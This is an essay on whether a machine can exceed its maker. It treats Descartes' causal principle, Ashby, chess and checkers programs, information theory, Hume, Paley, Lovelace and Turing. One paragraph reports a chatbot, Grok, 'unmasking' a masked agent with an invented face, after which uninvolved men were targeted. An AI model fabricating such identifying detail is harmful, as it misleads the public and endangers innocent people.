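# Can a machine exceed its maker? Descartes' dictum and the view that information limits intelligence

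## What does it mean to say that a machine cannot exceed its maker?

An old argument holds that a machine can do no more than its maker put into it, because an effect cannot contain more than its cause. This claim is called Descartes' dictum, after the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who used the premise that a total cause contains at least as much reality as its effect. "Maker" here means whoever builds or programs the machine, not the surroundings it later learns from. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the dictum and proposed a different limit. In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), he allowed that people can make machines as intelligent as they please, but held that neither machines nor people can exceed their "powers of receiving and processing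 information", whoever made them.

Chess programs that beat their own programmers seem to refute the dictum. Bob Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and Crafty, recalled in Treat's forum thread *Authors of chess engines getting crushed by their creations* (2019) that he won perhaps one game in a hundred against Cray Blitz in the early 1980s, and none five years later. These memories are decades old, and Hyatt also recalled that he and the program had about the same rating, which should have meant roughly even scores. Another programmer in the thread, rated around 1500, agreed with Hyatt that such defeats were nothing new, and described taking a self-written program to the local club in 1999, where it beat a few people rated between 1700 and 2100. The writer of an engine called Pulsar, however, thought that a draw against it at its hardest level might still be possible.

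What does a result like that refute? The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers, accepts as historical fact that computers outplay their programmers, and then sets the fact aside, because the question that interests philosophers is whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put in. A person could lose every game to a program and still deny that. The dictum has at least four readings:

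1. Performance: the machine cannot do a task better than its maker can.
2. Foresight: the machine cannot do anything that its maker did not foresee.
3. Knowledge: the machine cannot hold knowledge that its maker lacked.
4. Design: the machine cannot contain more design than its maker put in.

### Four cases that separate the readings

Hyatt's defeats count against the performance reading, but Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, had already explained why such defeats show little else. Shannon (1950), in *A Chess-Playing Machine*, described a program that would list the legal moves and replies a short way ahead, score the resulting positions (a queen counts as nine pawns, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as about three) and play the move with the best score. Such a machine "might well defeat the program designer". But the designer knows the procedure and could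 beat the machine by carrying it out by hand to a greater depth, though this would take several weeks for each move, against the machine's few minutes. So the performance reading fails when moves are timed. The machine has no chess knowledge that the designer lacks, and no working part that the designer did not write. A designer who loses has not worked out the machine's moves in advance, but could have done so with enough patience.

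A random element removes even that possibility. Shannon pointed out that the machine as described would always make the same move in the same position, so an opponent who had won once could win every time by repeating the game. He suggested adding a "statistical element", so that the machine picks at random among moves that score about equally. If the randomness comes from a physical source, the designer cannot predict which of these moves comes next, however patiently they work through the program. The foresight reading is then false, even though the machine has learned nothing and its moves are, by its own scoring, no better than before.

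Anyone who wants a weightier counterexample needs a move that is unforeseen and also good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, point to move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong and novel move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. (Strictly, the dictum concerns the surprise of makers, not of spectators.)

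For the knowledge reading, the clearest case is a table of perfect play that Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed for chess endings with at most five pieces on the board. The program works backwards from checkmate. It lists every possible arrangement of the pieces, marks those that are checkmate, then marks those from which one side can give mate next move, then those in which the other side cannot avoid such a position, and so on until it can mark no more. The unmarked positions are draws. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010), Thompson's results overturned centuries of belief that certain endings were drawn, though some of the wins require more than a hundred perfect moves. One ending once thought drawn is two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed a defensive set-up with which the knight's side could hold, but exhaustive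 computation later showed that the bishops generally win, in as many as 78 moves. In 1988 the international chess federation lengthened its fifty-move limit for this ending and a few others, then went back to fifty in 1992.

Thompson understood every step of the procedure but did not know what it would find. This refutes the knowledge reading if a correct table counts as knowledge, which some people will deny. Schut and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a concept is a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, for patterns that seem to be missing from human games. Then they showed positions that exemplify these patterns to four grandmasters, including former and current world champions. In one position, most players would capture with a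 rook to press the attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the far side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters found such moves more often than before. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, but their improvement makes it hard to maintain that the program had no knowledge.

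None of this refutes the design reading. Every entry in Thompson's table follows from the rules of chess and a short procedure, both of which Thompson supplied. Shannon's machine also fits the design reading, since it keeps only what its designer gave it. Its chief weakness, according to the extract that *Scientific American* reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, is that "it will not learn by its mistakes".

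AlphaZero does learn, which poses some difficulty for the design reading. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to representations that formed inside the network during training, although the program had never seen a human game and the network contained none of these concepts at the start. Nobody put the concepts in, but people had held them for generations, so the finding doesn't count against the knowledge reading.

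It is hard to say whether AlphaZero ended up with more design than its makers gave it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call the source of the information in AlphaZero's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) "surprisingly tricky" to identify. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network is large and plays better than any human. A defender of the dictum can answer that everything in the network was implicit in the rules and the algorithm, just as the table was. The disagreement is over whether "implicit in what the maker supplied" amounts to "put in by the maker", and no chess result will settle it. It would help to have a way to measure how much went in and how much came out.

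### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers the best-developed measure. Suppose 1,024 cards lie face down and someone has secretly chosen one. A good questioner asks whether the card is in the left half, then whether it is in the left half of what remains, and so on. The possibilities fall from 1,024 to 512 to 256, and after ten answers one card is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each answer decides between two equally likely possibilities, which takes one bit of information, so picking out the card takes 10 bits. In general, picking one of N equally likely things takes log₂ N bits. The number 1,024 also appears in Shannon's chess article, where a typical position offers about 32 moves with 32 replies to each. Picking out a move and its reply therefore takes about 10 bits, 5 for the move and 5 for the reply.

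Possibilities are seldom equally likely. Suppose that 512 of the 1,024 cards are copies of the ace of spades and the other 512 all differ, and that the task is to name the card that someone has drawn at random. It now pays to ask first whether it is the ace. Half the time the questioning ends there, and half the time it takes nine more questions, which makes 5.5 on average. Entropy is this average uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

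H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A rare value contributes a large logarithm but gets little weight. For the altered deck, the ace contributes ½ × 1 and the other cards together contribute ½ × 10, for the same total of 5.5 bits. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

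Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. In the earlier example of 1,024 different cards, uncertainty about the card starts at 10 bits. If the cards come in four suits of 256, a truthful informant who names the suit leaves 8 bits of uncertainty, so the suit carries 2 bits about the card. If half the cards are red and half are black, an informant who reports only the colour supplies 1 bit. If that informant gives the wrong colour one time in ten, at random, the report supplies only about 0.53 of a bit. So mutual information accounts for errors as well as vagueness. It also always concerns some particular thing, so a long and detailed message can carry no information about the card.

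### The data-processing inequality

Now let someone work on the message. X is the thing of interest, Y is a signal about it, and Z is whatever a person or machine computes from Y. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that if Z comes from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing cannot increase the information that a signal carries about its source. This holds even if the processing involves random choices, provided that they are independent of the source.

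The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X splits up in two ways, according to which of them one counts first:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z comes from Y alone. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y adds about X once Z is known, and it cannot be negative. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z), and the two are equal only when Z preserves all the information Y has about X.

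A police sketch illustrates this theorem. Suppose the culprit is one of 1,024 people, all equally likely, and the witness's description fits 64 of them. The description cuts the uncertainty from 10 bits to 6, so it carries 4 bits of information about the culprit's face. The artist has only this description to go on, but the sketch looks far more specific because it has to include details the witness never mentioned, such as the ears. The artist draws those ears from habit and general experience of faces, so they carry no information about this face, and someone who uses them to rule out suspects is likely to rule out the culprit. The sketch therefore carries at most 4 bits, and fewer if the artist leaves out something the witness described. It may well still be more useful than the description, because a passer-by can recognise a face more quickly from a drawing than from a paragraph.

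Something close to this happened in January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video, and a sharp image of a bare face soon circulated. In NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), Hany Farid, a specialist in digital image analysis, said that this kind of enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a picture can be clear and still be useless for identifying anyone. According to PolitiFact, the face was that of "a completely different person". A name of uncertain origin circulated with the picture, and at least two men with that name, neither linked to the shooting, became targets of public anger. The still held very little information about the lower half of the agent's face, and no program working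 from the still alone could have recovered more.

The theorem applies only when the artist works from the description alone. An artist who also talks to a second witness can draw a better likeness than the first description allows. The theorem also doesn't refer to makers. A machine that takes in signals from its surroundings can gain information about the world that its maker never had, and the inequality limits it only to what those signals contain.

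The theorem is also narrower than its slogan, "processing cannot increase information", suggests. The rules of chess determine whether two bishops beat a knight, so given the rules, the answer has probability one and entropy zero. By this measure, computing Thompson's table added no bits, yet it corrected a belief that players had held since at least 1851. Finzi and colleagues present this conflict as an apparent paradox, and their examples include AlphaZero and mathematicians who reason from axioms. They trace it partly to the theory's assumption that Shannon's measure describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows every consequence of the rules. A defender of the design reading who appeals to the inequality is relying on that observer, and would have to explain why it, rather than Thompson, is the right judge of what was in the machine to begin with.

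## Did Descartes hold that a machine cannot exceed its maker?

On the performance reading, Descartes did not hold that a machine cannot exceed its maker. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he remarked that a clock made only of wheels and springs counts the hours more accurately than people can with all their intelligence. The premise about total causes does appear in his work, but he used it to prove that God exists and mentioned machines in the proof only as a comparison. It is harder to decide whether the premise commits him to the design reading, because that depends on what he meant by "reality" and how much he counted as part of the "total cause".

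### The causal principle in the Third Meditation

By the Third Meditation (1641), Descartes has resolved to doubt whatever he can, and is sure only that he exists and has ideas. He wants to know whether any of those ideas could prove that something else exists.

For Descartes, an idea has *formal* reality as an act of thinking, the reality that anything has just by existing. It also has *objective* reality, which comes from what it represents. (This is nearly the reverse of what "objective" means today.) The idea of a stone and the idea of its shape are equally real as thoughts, but the idea of the stone has more objective reality, because a stone, unlike its shape, can exist without being a feature of something else. In the preface, Descartes (2012, in Ian Johnston's translation) uses a similar distinction to answer an objection. He says that an idea, as an operation of the intellect, cannot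 be more perfect than the person who has it, but the thing it represents can be.

The proof then goes like this:

1. Ideas differ in objective reality. Ideas of modes (shapes, motions and other states that exist only in something else) have the least, ideas of finite substances such as stones and minds have more, and the idea of God, an infinite substance, has the most.
2. The total cause of a thing contains at least as much reality as the thing does.
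3. The same goes for what an idea represents. One idea may come from another, but the series cannot run back for ever. It must end in a cause that really has whatever the idea merely represents.
4. Descartes is a finite substance, so he does not have enough reality to be the original cause of his idea of an infinite one.
5. Something infinite therefore exists, and it caused the idea.

Step 2 is the causal principle. Descartes thought it evident, and supported it with two rhetorical questions: where could an effect get its reality, if not from its cause, and how could the cause give that reality without having it? He was treating causation as a kind of handing over. Descartes could explain how a match starts a forest fire that gives off far more heat than the match by saying that the match is not the total cause, since the wood and the air contribute too. Similarly, a builder is not the total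 cause of what a machine does, because the builder does not make the laws of mechanics and seldom makes the steel or supplies the power. Getting from the causal principle to the dictum requires replacing "total cause" with "maker", and nothing in the proof justifies that.

The logician Kurt Gödel saw the same gap in a closely related claim. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) quotes his view that a creator must know everything about what he creates, because his creatures have no properties "except those he has given them". The line comes from a 1951 lecture in which Gödel argued that mathematics is not purely a human creation. He foresaw the objection that engineers cannot predict everything their machines will do. He thought it a poor one, because engineers build machines from given material rather than out of nothing, and so he did not apply his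 principle to them.

In the appendix to John Veitch's translation, *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes also distinguishes two ways in which a cause can contain something. It contains a thing *formally* if it has that very thing, as a fire has the heat it passes to a kettle. It contains a thing *eminently* if it has something greater that can serve in its place, roughly as a person with a hundred-pound note can settle a ten-pound debt without owning a ten-pound note. God can make stones without being made of stone because he contains them eminently. Human minds have some of this power too. In the Third Meditation, Descartes allows that he, considered only as a thinking thing, might contain shape and motion eminently, because they are only modes and he is a substance.

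This makes the principle very permissive. Skill at chess would be a mode and a programmer is a substance, so a programmer has more than enough reality to cause any degree of that skill. For the principle to limit machines, greater skill would have to count as more reality, but the three ranks in step 1 don't distinguish degrees of skill. The dictum needs a finer scale, and Descartes sometimes writes as if there were one, for instance when he says that heat can only come from something at least as perfect as heat.

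Thomas Hobbes, in the third set of objections printed with the *Meditations*, asked whether reality can come in degrees at all. Descartes repeated his ranks and said that they were self-evident. They make some sense as a ranking by dependence, since a shape depends on a body and every finite thing, in his view, depends on God. But they don't measure ability. A clockmaker and a clock are both finite things, so they have the same rank however well the clock keeps time.

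The second set of objections, which Marin Mersenne collected, included a counterexample. Many people then believed that sun, rain and earth could produce flies and plants. The objectors argued that life is nobler than anything lifeless, so these effects seemed to exceed their causes. Descartes answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. If they do have one, he added, it must have come from some cause besides the sun, rain and earth. He thought it unreasonable to doubt an evident principle just because one had not identified every cause of a fly.

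Biologists have given up the example, but both halves of the reply still matter. If a surplus in the effect always comes from an unnoticed cause, no example could refute the principle. A follower of Descartes who sees a program beat its programmer therefore has no reason to deny the result, and should look for the rest of the cause. The claim that a fly has no more perfection than mud is stranger, because a fly is an intricate mechanism and the claim implies that intricacy is not a perfection. Yet in his remarks on machines, Descartes treats intricacy as something that needs an adequate cause.

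Descartes comes closest to the dictum in his reply to Pierre Gassendi, in the fifth set of replies. Gassendi had argued that a builder gives a house its reality only by passing on what came from elsewhere. Descartes answered that the perfection of a thing's form can exist beforehand only in its efficient cause, meaning whatever brings the thing about, and never in its material. On this view, the bricks contribute nothing to the design of a house, so if the builder is the only agent at work, all of the design must come from the builder. This is the design reading, or something very close to it. But the reply doesn't rule out that some of the design came from the builder's teachers and predecessors.

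### The idea of an ingenious machine

Descartes brought up machines in his reply to Johannes Caterus, a Dutch priest who wrote the first set of objections. Caterus denied that objective reality needs a cause. He argued that for the sun to be "in the intellect" in this sense is only for someone to be thinking of it, which adds nothing real that would need explaining. Descartes answered that if someone has in mind the design of a very intricate machine, it is reasonable to ask how they came by it, and nobody would accept the answer that it is only a thought. Something must explain why it is a thought of this machine and not of some other.

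That seems right, and it is a good answer to Caterus. But it shows only that the design in someone's head needs an explanation, not that whatever explains the design must already contain as much ingenuity, which is what the dictum requires.

Descartes gives a short version of the comparison in the synopsis of the *Meditations*, where he traces the "objective ingenuity" of the idea of a machine to the technical skill of the craftsman who has the idea, or of someone else who passed it on. He used the comparison again in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), and article 17 of Part I is the closest of these texts to the dictum. If someone has the idea of a highly ingenious machine, Descartes writes, we may ask where the idea came from. They may have seen such a machine made by someone else, studied mechanics thoroughly, or had enough genius to invent it unaided. The first and principal cause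 of the idea must contain in reality, either formally or eminently, all the ingenuity that the idea contains only as a picture would.

In this passage, Descartes reasons from the idea of a machine back to the source of that idea. He does not discuss what the machine could do if it were built, or whether its inventor could do it equally well. A clockmaker may understand every part of a clock, and so possess all the ingenuity of its design, yet be unable to count seconds as evenly as the clock does.

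The passage even allows a maker to be less ingenious than the machine. An apprentice who has studied a fine clock can build a copy from his idea of it, though the ingenuity was someone else's. Descartes requires only that the chain of causes end with one that is ingenious enough.

This suits ordinary invention, where someone plans the machine before it is built. It is harder to apply when nobody has such a plan. The makers of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, had an idea of its learning procedure but not of the particular network it would produce. Article 17 is about ideas that people have, so it does not cover this case, and a defender of the dictum has to rely on the general principle about total causes.

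### What Descartes thought machines could not do

In Part V of the *Discourse*, Descartes set a limit on machines that does not depend on who makes them. He wrote that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that we could tell a machine in human shape from a real person in two ways. First, the machine might ask what we wanted or cry out that it hurt, depending on where we touched it, but it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do many things as well as any of us, or perhaps better, but it would certainly fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding.

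His reason is that a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation. He thought it "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough different arrangements for all the occasions of life, by which he meant that a sensible person could safely rule it out, though it involved no contradiction. His claim is therefore closer to an estimate than a proof, and for language the estimate was wrong, since chatbots now give sensible answers to almost anything people ask. Descartes also had no notion of a general-purpose computer, in which one mechanism can run any number of programs.

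Descartes applied this limit even to machines made by God, so the dictum can't explain it as a shortcoming that machines inherit from their human makers. He took the bodies of animals and people to be machines, and in the *Discourse* he described such a body as "made by the hands of God" (quoted in Wheeler's *God's Machines*). He thought these machines were incomparably better ordered than any that people could invent, yet he held that animals fail both tests. By the causal principle, an infinite maker has enough reality to produce anything, so if machines were limited only by how much reality their maker had, God's machines would have no limit. Descartes located the obstacle in matter. He concluded that no arrangement of matter could yield a rational soul, so God must create the soul separately.

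The maker does matter in one respect. A clock that tells the wrong time follows the laws of nature just as exactly as a good clock, so something else must make it a bad one. Wheeler finds two accounts of this in Descartes. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes discusses a patient with dropsy, whose throat is dry although the body does not need a drink, and treats "disordered" as merely a label that we apply to the patient's nature from outside. Elsewhere, the standard seems to come from God's design. For machines that people build, Wheeler finds it plausible that correct functioning depends on what the designer intended. But designers can intend a machine to do something they cannot do themselves, as clockmakers always have.

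### How Descartes' name became attached to the dictum

It is unclear who first credited the dictum to Descartes. An obvious candidate is Ashby, whose article "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" is listed under 1952 in the bibliography on ashby.info. But it is also unclear whether he named Descartes in that article, and the surrounding evidence gives only weak hints.

Most of those hints point away from Descartes. The editor's introduction to Ashby's papers connects the article with the argument from design for God's existence, which takes the design reading as an allegedly "self-evident truth", but does not mention Descartes there. Four years after the article, Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) attributed to an unnamed "critic" the argument that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. That paper used the word "dictum", but for an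 imagined medieval engineer's view that no machine could amplify a man's power. The index to Ashby's private journal has no entry that mentions Descartes on ashby.info's *Chess* or *Design* pages. None of this is decisive, since writers often name a philosopher in one paper and not in the next.

Even the premise predates Descartes. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that any perfection in an effect must exist in its cause, either in the same form or in a more eminent one. Descartes' name is perhaps best taken as a label for this older idea, to which he added a memorable example about a machine.

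Ashby came to doubt an assumption that this old thought shares with the dictum, that design is a quantity which things contain. In a 1955 journal summary, included on ashby.info's page of entries about design, he warned that designing a machine takes only what is needed to select it from what is available, and that there is "no unique quantity 'in' a machine". If he is right, the same machine could take a great deal of design to select from one stock of parts and very little from another, and the question of whether it holds more design than its maker put in has no answer until someone specifies the stock.

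### Hume's shipbuilder

The dictum also implies that a fine machine must have a maker at least as fine, and the argument from design depends on an inference of this kind. Cleanthes, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), gives a version of the argument. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* quotes, he calls the world "one great machine", made up of endless smaller ones. Its parts fit together as the parts of human machines do, only far better. He concludes that the world's author has a mind something like ours, but with powers greater in proportion to the work.

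In Part V another character, the sceptic Philo, answers with the example of a ship. Anyone who admires such a complicated, useful and beautiful machine will think highly of the carpenter who built it, and will be surprised to find that he is a "stupid mechanic" who copied other people, using an art that had improved slowly over many ages of trials, mistakes, corrections and disputes. Philo suggests that many worlds may have been botched and bungled before this one, and that several gods may have built the world together, since many people work together to build a ship.

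Descartes could accept Philo's copyist, since he had already said that a craftsman may have got an idea from someone else. He could not easily accept Philo's account of how the copied design arose. Step 3 of his proof requires a chain of ideas to end in a cause that really has everything the idea represents, and Philo's chain does not end in such a cause. The first person to float on a log did not have the idea of a warship, and no later shipwright needed to contribute more than a small change. Failures at sea then helped to show which changes were worth keeping. The finished ship can therefore contain more ingenuity than any one person ever had.

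A defender of the causal principle can say that the ship's total cause is the whole history of shipbuilding, including the sea, and that this total was ingenious enough. That may be true, but the principle then supports no conclusion about the carpenter or any other particular maker. Philo's example is therefore very damaging to the dictum if "maker" means an individual, but less so if it means everyone who ever worked on the design. The ship does not show that design can arise without minds, because human minds are involved throughout Philo's history, which includes deliberation as well as mistakes.

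The encyclopedia's article divides the religious argument into two steps, one from order in nature to a designer and another that identifies the designer as God. The ship example does not undermine the first step, at least if a group of incompetent makers can count as a designer. It blocks the second step because one can no longer infer the wisdom or the number of the makers from the quality of the work.

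Hume objected more generally to the causal principle. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we can learn what causes what only from experience, and that, as far as reason can show in advance, anything may produce anything. If Hume is right, Descartes' rhetorical question about where else an effect could get its reality has no force, because an effect's reality need not be transferred from its cause. We would have to find out by observation whether makers ever produce machines that surpass them.

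### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English clergyman, restated the argument from design in *Natural Theology* (1802). Someone who finds a watch on a heath and sees how its parts work together to tell the time will conclude that it had a maker. Paley then considers a case that bears directly on the dictum, in which the finder discovers that the watch, as it runs, also makes another watch like itself, using moulds, lathes and files that it contains. He asks whether this makes the watchmaker unnecessary.

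Paley thought a watch that could make another watch would only increase the finder's admiration for the watchmaker. The first watch is in some sense the maker of the second, but it did not design the second the way a carpenter designs a chair. Similarly, a stream may turn the wheel of a corn mill, but nobody says that the stream designed the mill. Supposing that the first watch came from an earlier one, and so on to infinity, does not explain where the design came from, because each watch inherits its design.

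Hume had given Philo an opposing argument in Part VII of the *Dialogues*. Trees and animals give order to their offspring without knowing anything about that order. According to Philo, we see order come from reproduction more often than from reason, so we need not assume that reason lies behind reproduction. Paley's watch is a good reply up to a point. Reproduction explains how a particular tree got its order, given that its parent had it, but not why ordered things of that kind exist at all. But it doesn't follow that the explanation has to be a mind.

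Paley's example supports the dictum less than it may seem to. Paley infers a watchmaker with the skill to design a watch that builds watches. He need not suppose that this person can keep time as well as the watch does, or cut gears as accurately as the lathes inside it, so the example doesn't support the performance reading. It gives some support to the design reading, because a watch that copies itself exactly adds nothing to what it passes on.

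But this assumes exact copying. The copies might instead differ slightly, with some differences improving the timekeeping and the better watches leaving more copies than the rest. Paley's watch argument does not cover this case, which Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection later made important. Paley came nearest to it in a later chapter, where he considered the suggestion that living things are the survivors of every form that chance had produced. He rejected it partly because he thought that if chance had produced every possible form, we ought to see many creatures that are missing, such as unicorns and mermaids.

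## Can a computer do only what its programmers tell it to do?

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess at all. His essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* was about the Turk, a mechanical figure that toured American cities and played against members of the public. Poe compared it with the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. In arithmetic, each step follows necessarily from the data, so an inventor can build a mechanism to carry out the steps in order. In chess, Poe wrote, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and the opponent may do any of several things, so a mechanism would have no fixed sequence to follow. He correctly concluded that someone was hiding inside the Turk.

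His argument was wrong, though. A chess machine needs a rule for choosing a move in whatever position comes up, not a set sequence of moves. The program Shannon described in 1950 was such a rule. By 1836 Babbage was already designing a second machine, the Analytical Engine, which could have followed a rule like this because its next step could depend on the result of the last. The most famous remark about what computers cannot do comes from an account of that machine.

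### Lovelace's two claims

Babbage lectured on the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea wrote up the lectures in French in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842). Ada Lovelace translated the article into English and added notes longer than the article itself, *Notes by the Translator* (1843). According to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*, nobody ever built the engine at full scale, so her notes are still the most complete description of its more advanced abilities.

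In the last of them, Note G, Lovelace begins by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She also warns against the opposite mistake of undervaluing something once the exaggerations come to light. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

People tend to quote these as a single claim, but the first denies the engine a power and the second grants it one. The second does not contain the word "only". Lovelace came close to adding it in Note A, where she says that the engine's powers extend as far as our knowledge of the laws of mathematical analysis. But, as she made clear, someone can know how to order a calculation without knowing how it will come out. In Note F, she considers eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. Three punched cards, used repeatedly, could direct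 all 330 rounds of the calculation, and nobody need have worked out the answer beforehand. She also mentions about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion. Three astronomers had calculated them, and their results agreed exactly for only 101. For fourteen, they disagreed even on the sign. Lovelace expected the engine to get rid of such errors of calculation.

So she rejected the performance reading of the dictum, that a machine cannot do a task better than its maker. She also rejected the foresight reading, if foresight means knowing the results.

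By "originate" she meant more than producing new results. She wrote that the engine can follow analysis but has no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", so it cannot predict that there is a theorem to find. She imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them. This would produce numbers that nobody had thought of obtaining, but she dismissed it as little more than a "philosophical amusement".

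Lovelace's remarks on music are harder to fit in. She wrote in Note A that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length and complexity if someone could express the relations between musical notes as operations. Presumably she would have credited the music to whoever found the rules. That is close to the design reading, and it seems too generous to the rule-writer, because someone who writes down the rules of harmony has not composed every piece that obeys them.

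The difference between the two claims is clearest when a machine learns. Suppose we know how to order a machine to improve with practice. Whatever it then learns falls under Lovelace's second claim, because we ordered the learning, even though no one ordered that particular result. The second claim doesn't settle whether the machine originated the result.

### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and gave several answers to it. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words left open whether someone could build a machine that would "think for itself". Turing added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. It follows that if any such computer can originate something, the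 Analytical Engine could have done so too, but this doesn't show that any of them can.

Later in the article he restates the objection as the claim that a machine "can only do what we tell it to do". He added the word "only", and most later discussions have kept it.

One version of the objection holds that machines never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught, or come from following well-known general principles. This is a good reply to anyone who judges machines by a stricter standard than people, but it leaves open the possibility that neither originates anything.

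Another version holds that machines never take us by surprise. Turing reported that they surprised him very often, mainly because he worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. This doesn't prove much, since a more careful Turing would have been surprised less, just as the designer of Shannon's chess machine could, with patience, have predicted its moves. Later in the article, Turing describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Nobody would say that this program originated anything, and Turing knew exactly how it worked.

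Turing expected his critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book, so the critics cannot use this point against machines alone. But a book can surprise its readers even though its author originated everything in it. Surprise should therefore be weak evidence that a machine has originated anything, and Turing's reply weakens his own evidence as well as the objection.

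His best reply traces the objection to a mistaken assumption. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no value in merely working them out. This is the same idealisation as the observer with unlimited computing power, for whom Thompson's table of chess endings contained nothing new. Without it, we can no longer infer that we already had an answer just because it follows from what we told the machine. This defeats the knowledge reading. A defender of the design reading can agree that consequences are worth having and still say that working them out is all a machine ever does.

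Turing's last reply is that a machine could learn. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments and instead offered comparisons, which he called a recitation "tending to produce belief". On the usual view, an idea put into a machine produces a response that dies away, like the sound of a piano string. A neutron that enters a small pile of nuclear fuel also causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, while a few can turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

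If this worked, the programmer would tell the machine how to learn, and most of what it knew would come from elsewhere. The machine would then be doing more than its programmer told it to do, though a critic could insist on counting the teacher as a second programmer.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, supplied an example in 1959 with a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It chose its moves much as Shannon's chess machine did, and assumed that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and could go as far as twenty when captures were pending. What was new was the way it arrived at its scoring rule. Apart from a fixed term for the number of pieces on each side, the score was

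w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

where each f measures how the two sides compare on some feature of the position, such as freedom of movement, and each w is the weight that the program gives to it. A negative weight means that the program treats the feature as a disadvantage.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 features that he thought might matter, without saying which were important or even which were good or bad. The program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. At each turn it compared the score it had given the position on its previous turn with the score it now reached by looking ahead. Looking ahead makes up for some of the faults in a scoring rule, so the later score was usually more accurate. If it was higher than the earlier one, the features that had counted in the program's favour probably needed more weight, and those that had counted against it less. If it was lower, the reverse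 applied. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights accordingly. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of that list replaced it.

The program got much of its practice by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during each game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta adopted its scoring rule. When Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on a rule that small changes could not improve.

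Over the first series of 28 games, Alpha improved from extremely poor play to what people described as better than average. In the second series, many of the weights started with the wrong sign, which became clear after thirteen or fourteen games, and the program corrected them. Samuel reported that after only eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program.

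Samuel's program could not invent its own features or change its goal by playing. Samuel knew no satisfactory way to make it invent features. He fixed the rule that having more pieces is good, and remarked that if he had reversed it, the program would have learned to give its pieces away better and better.

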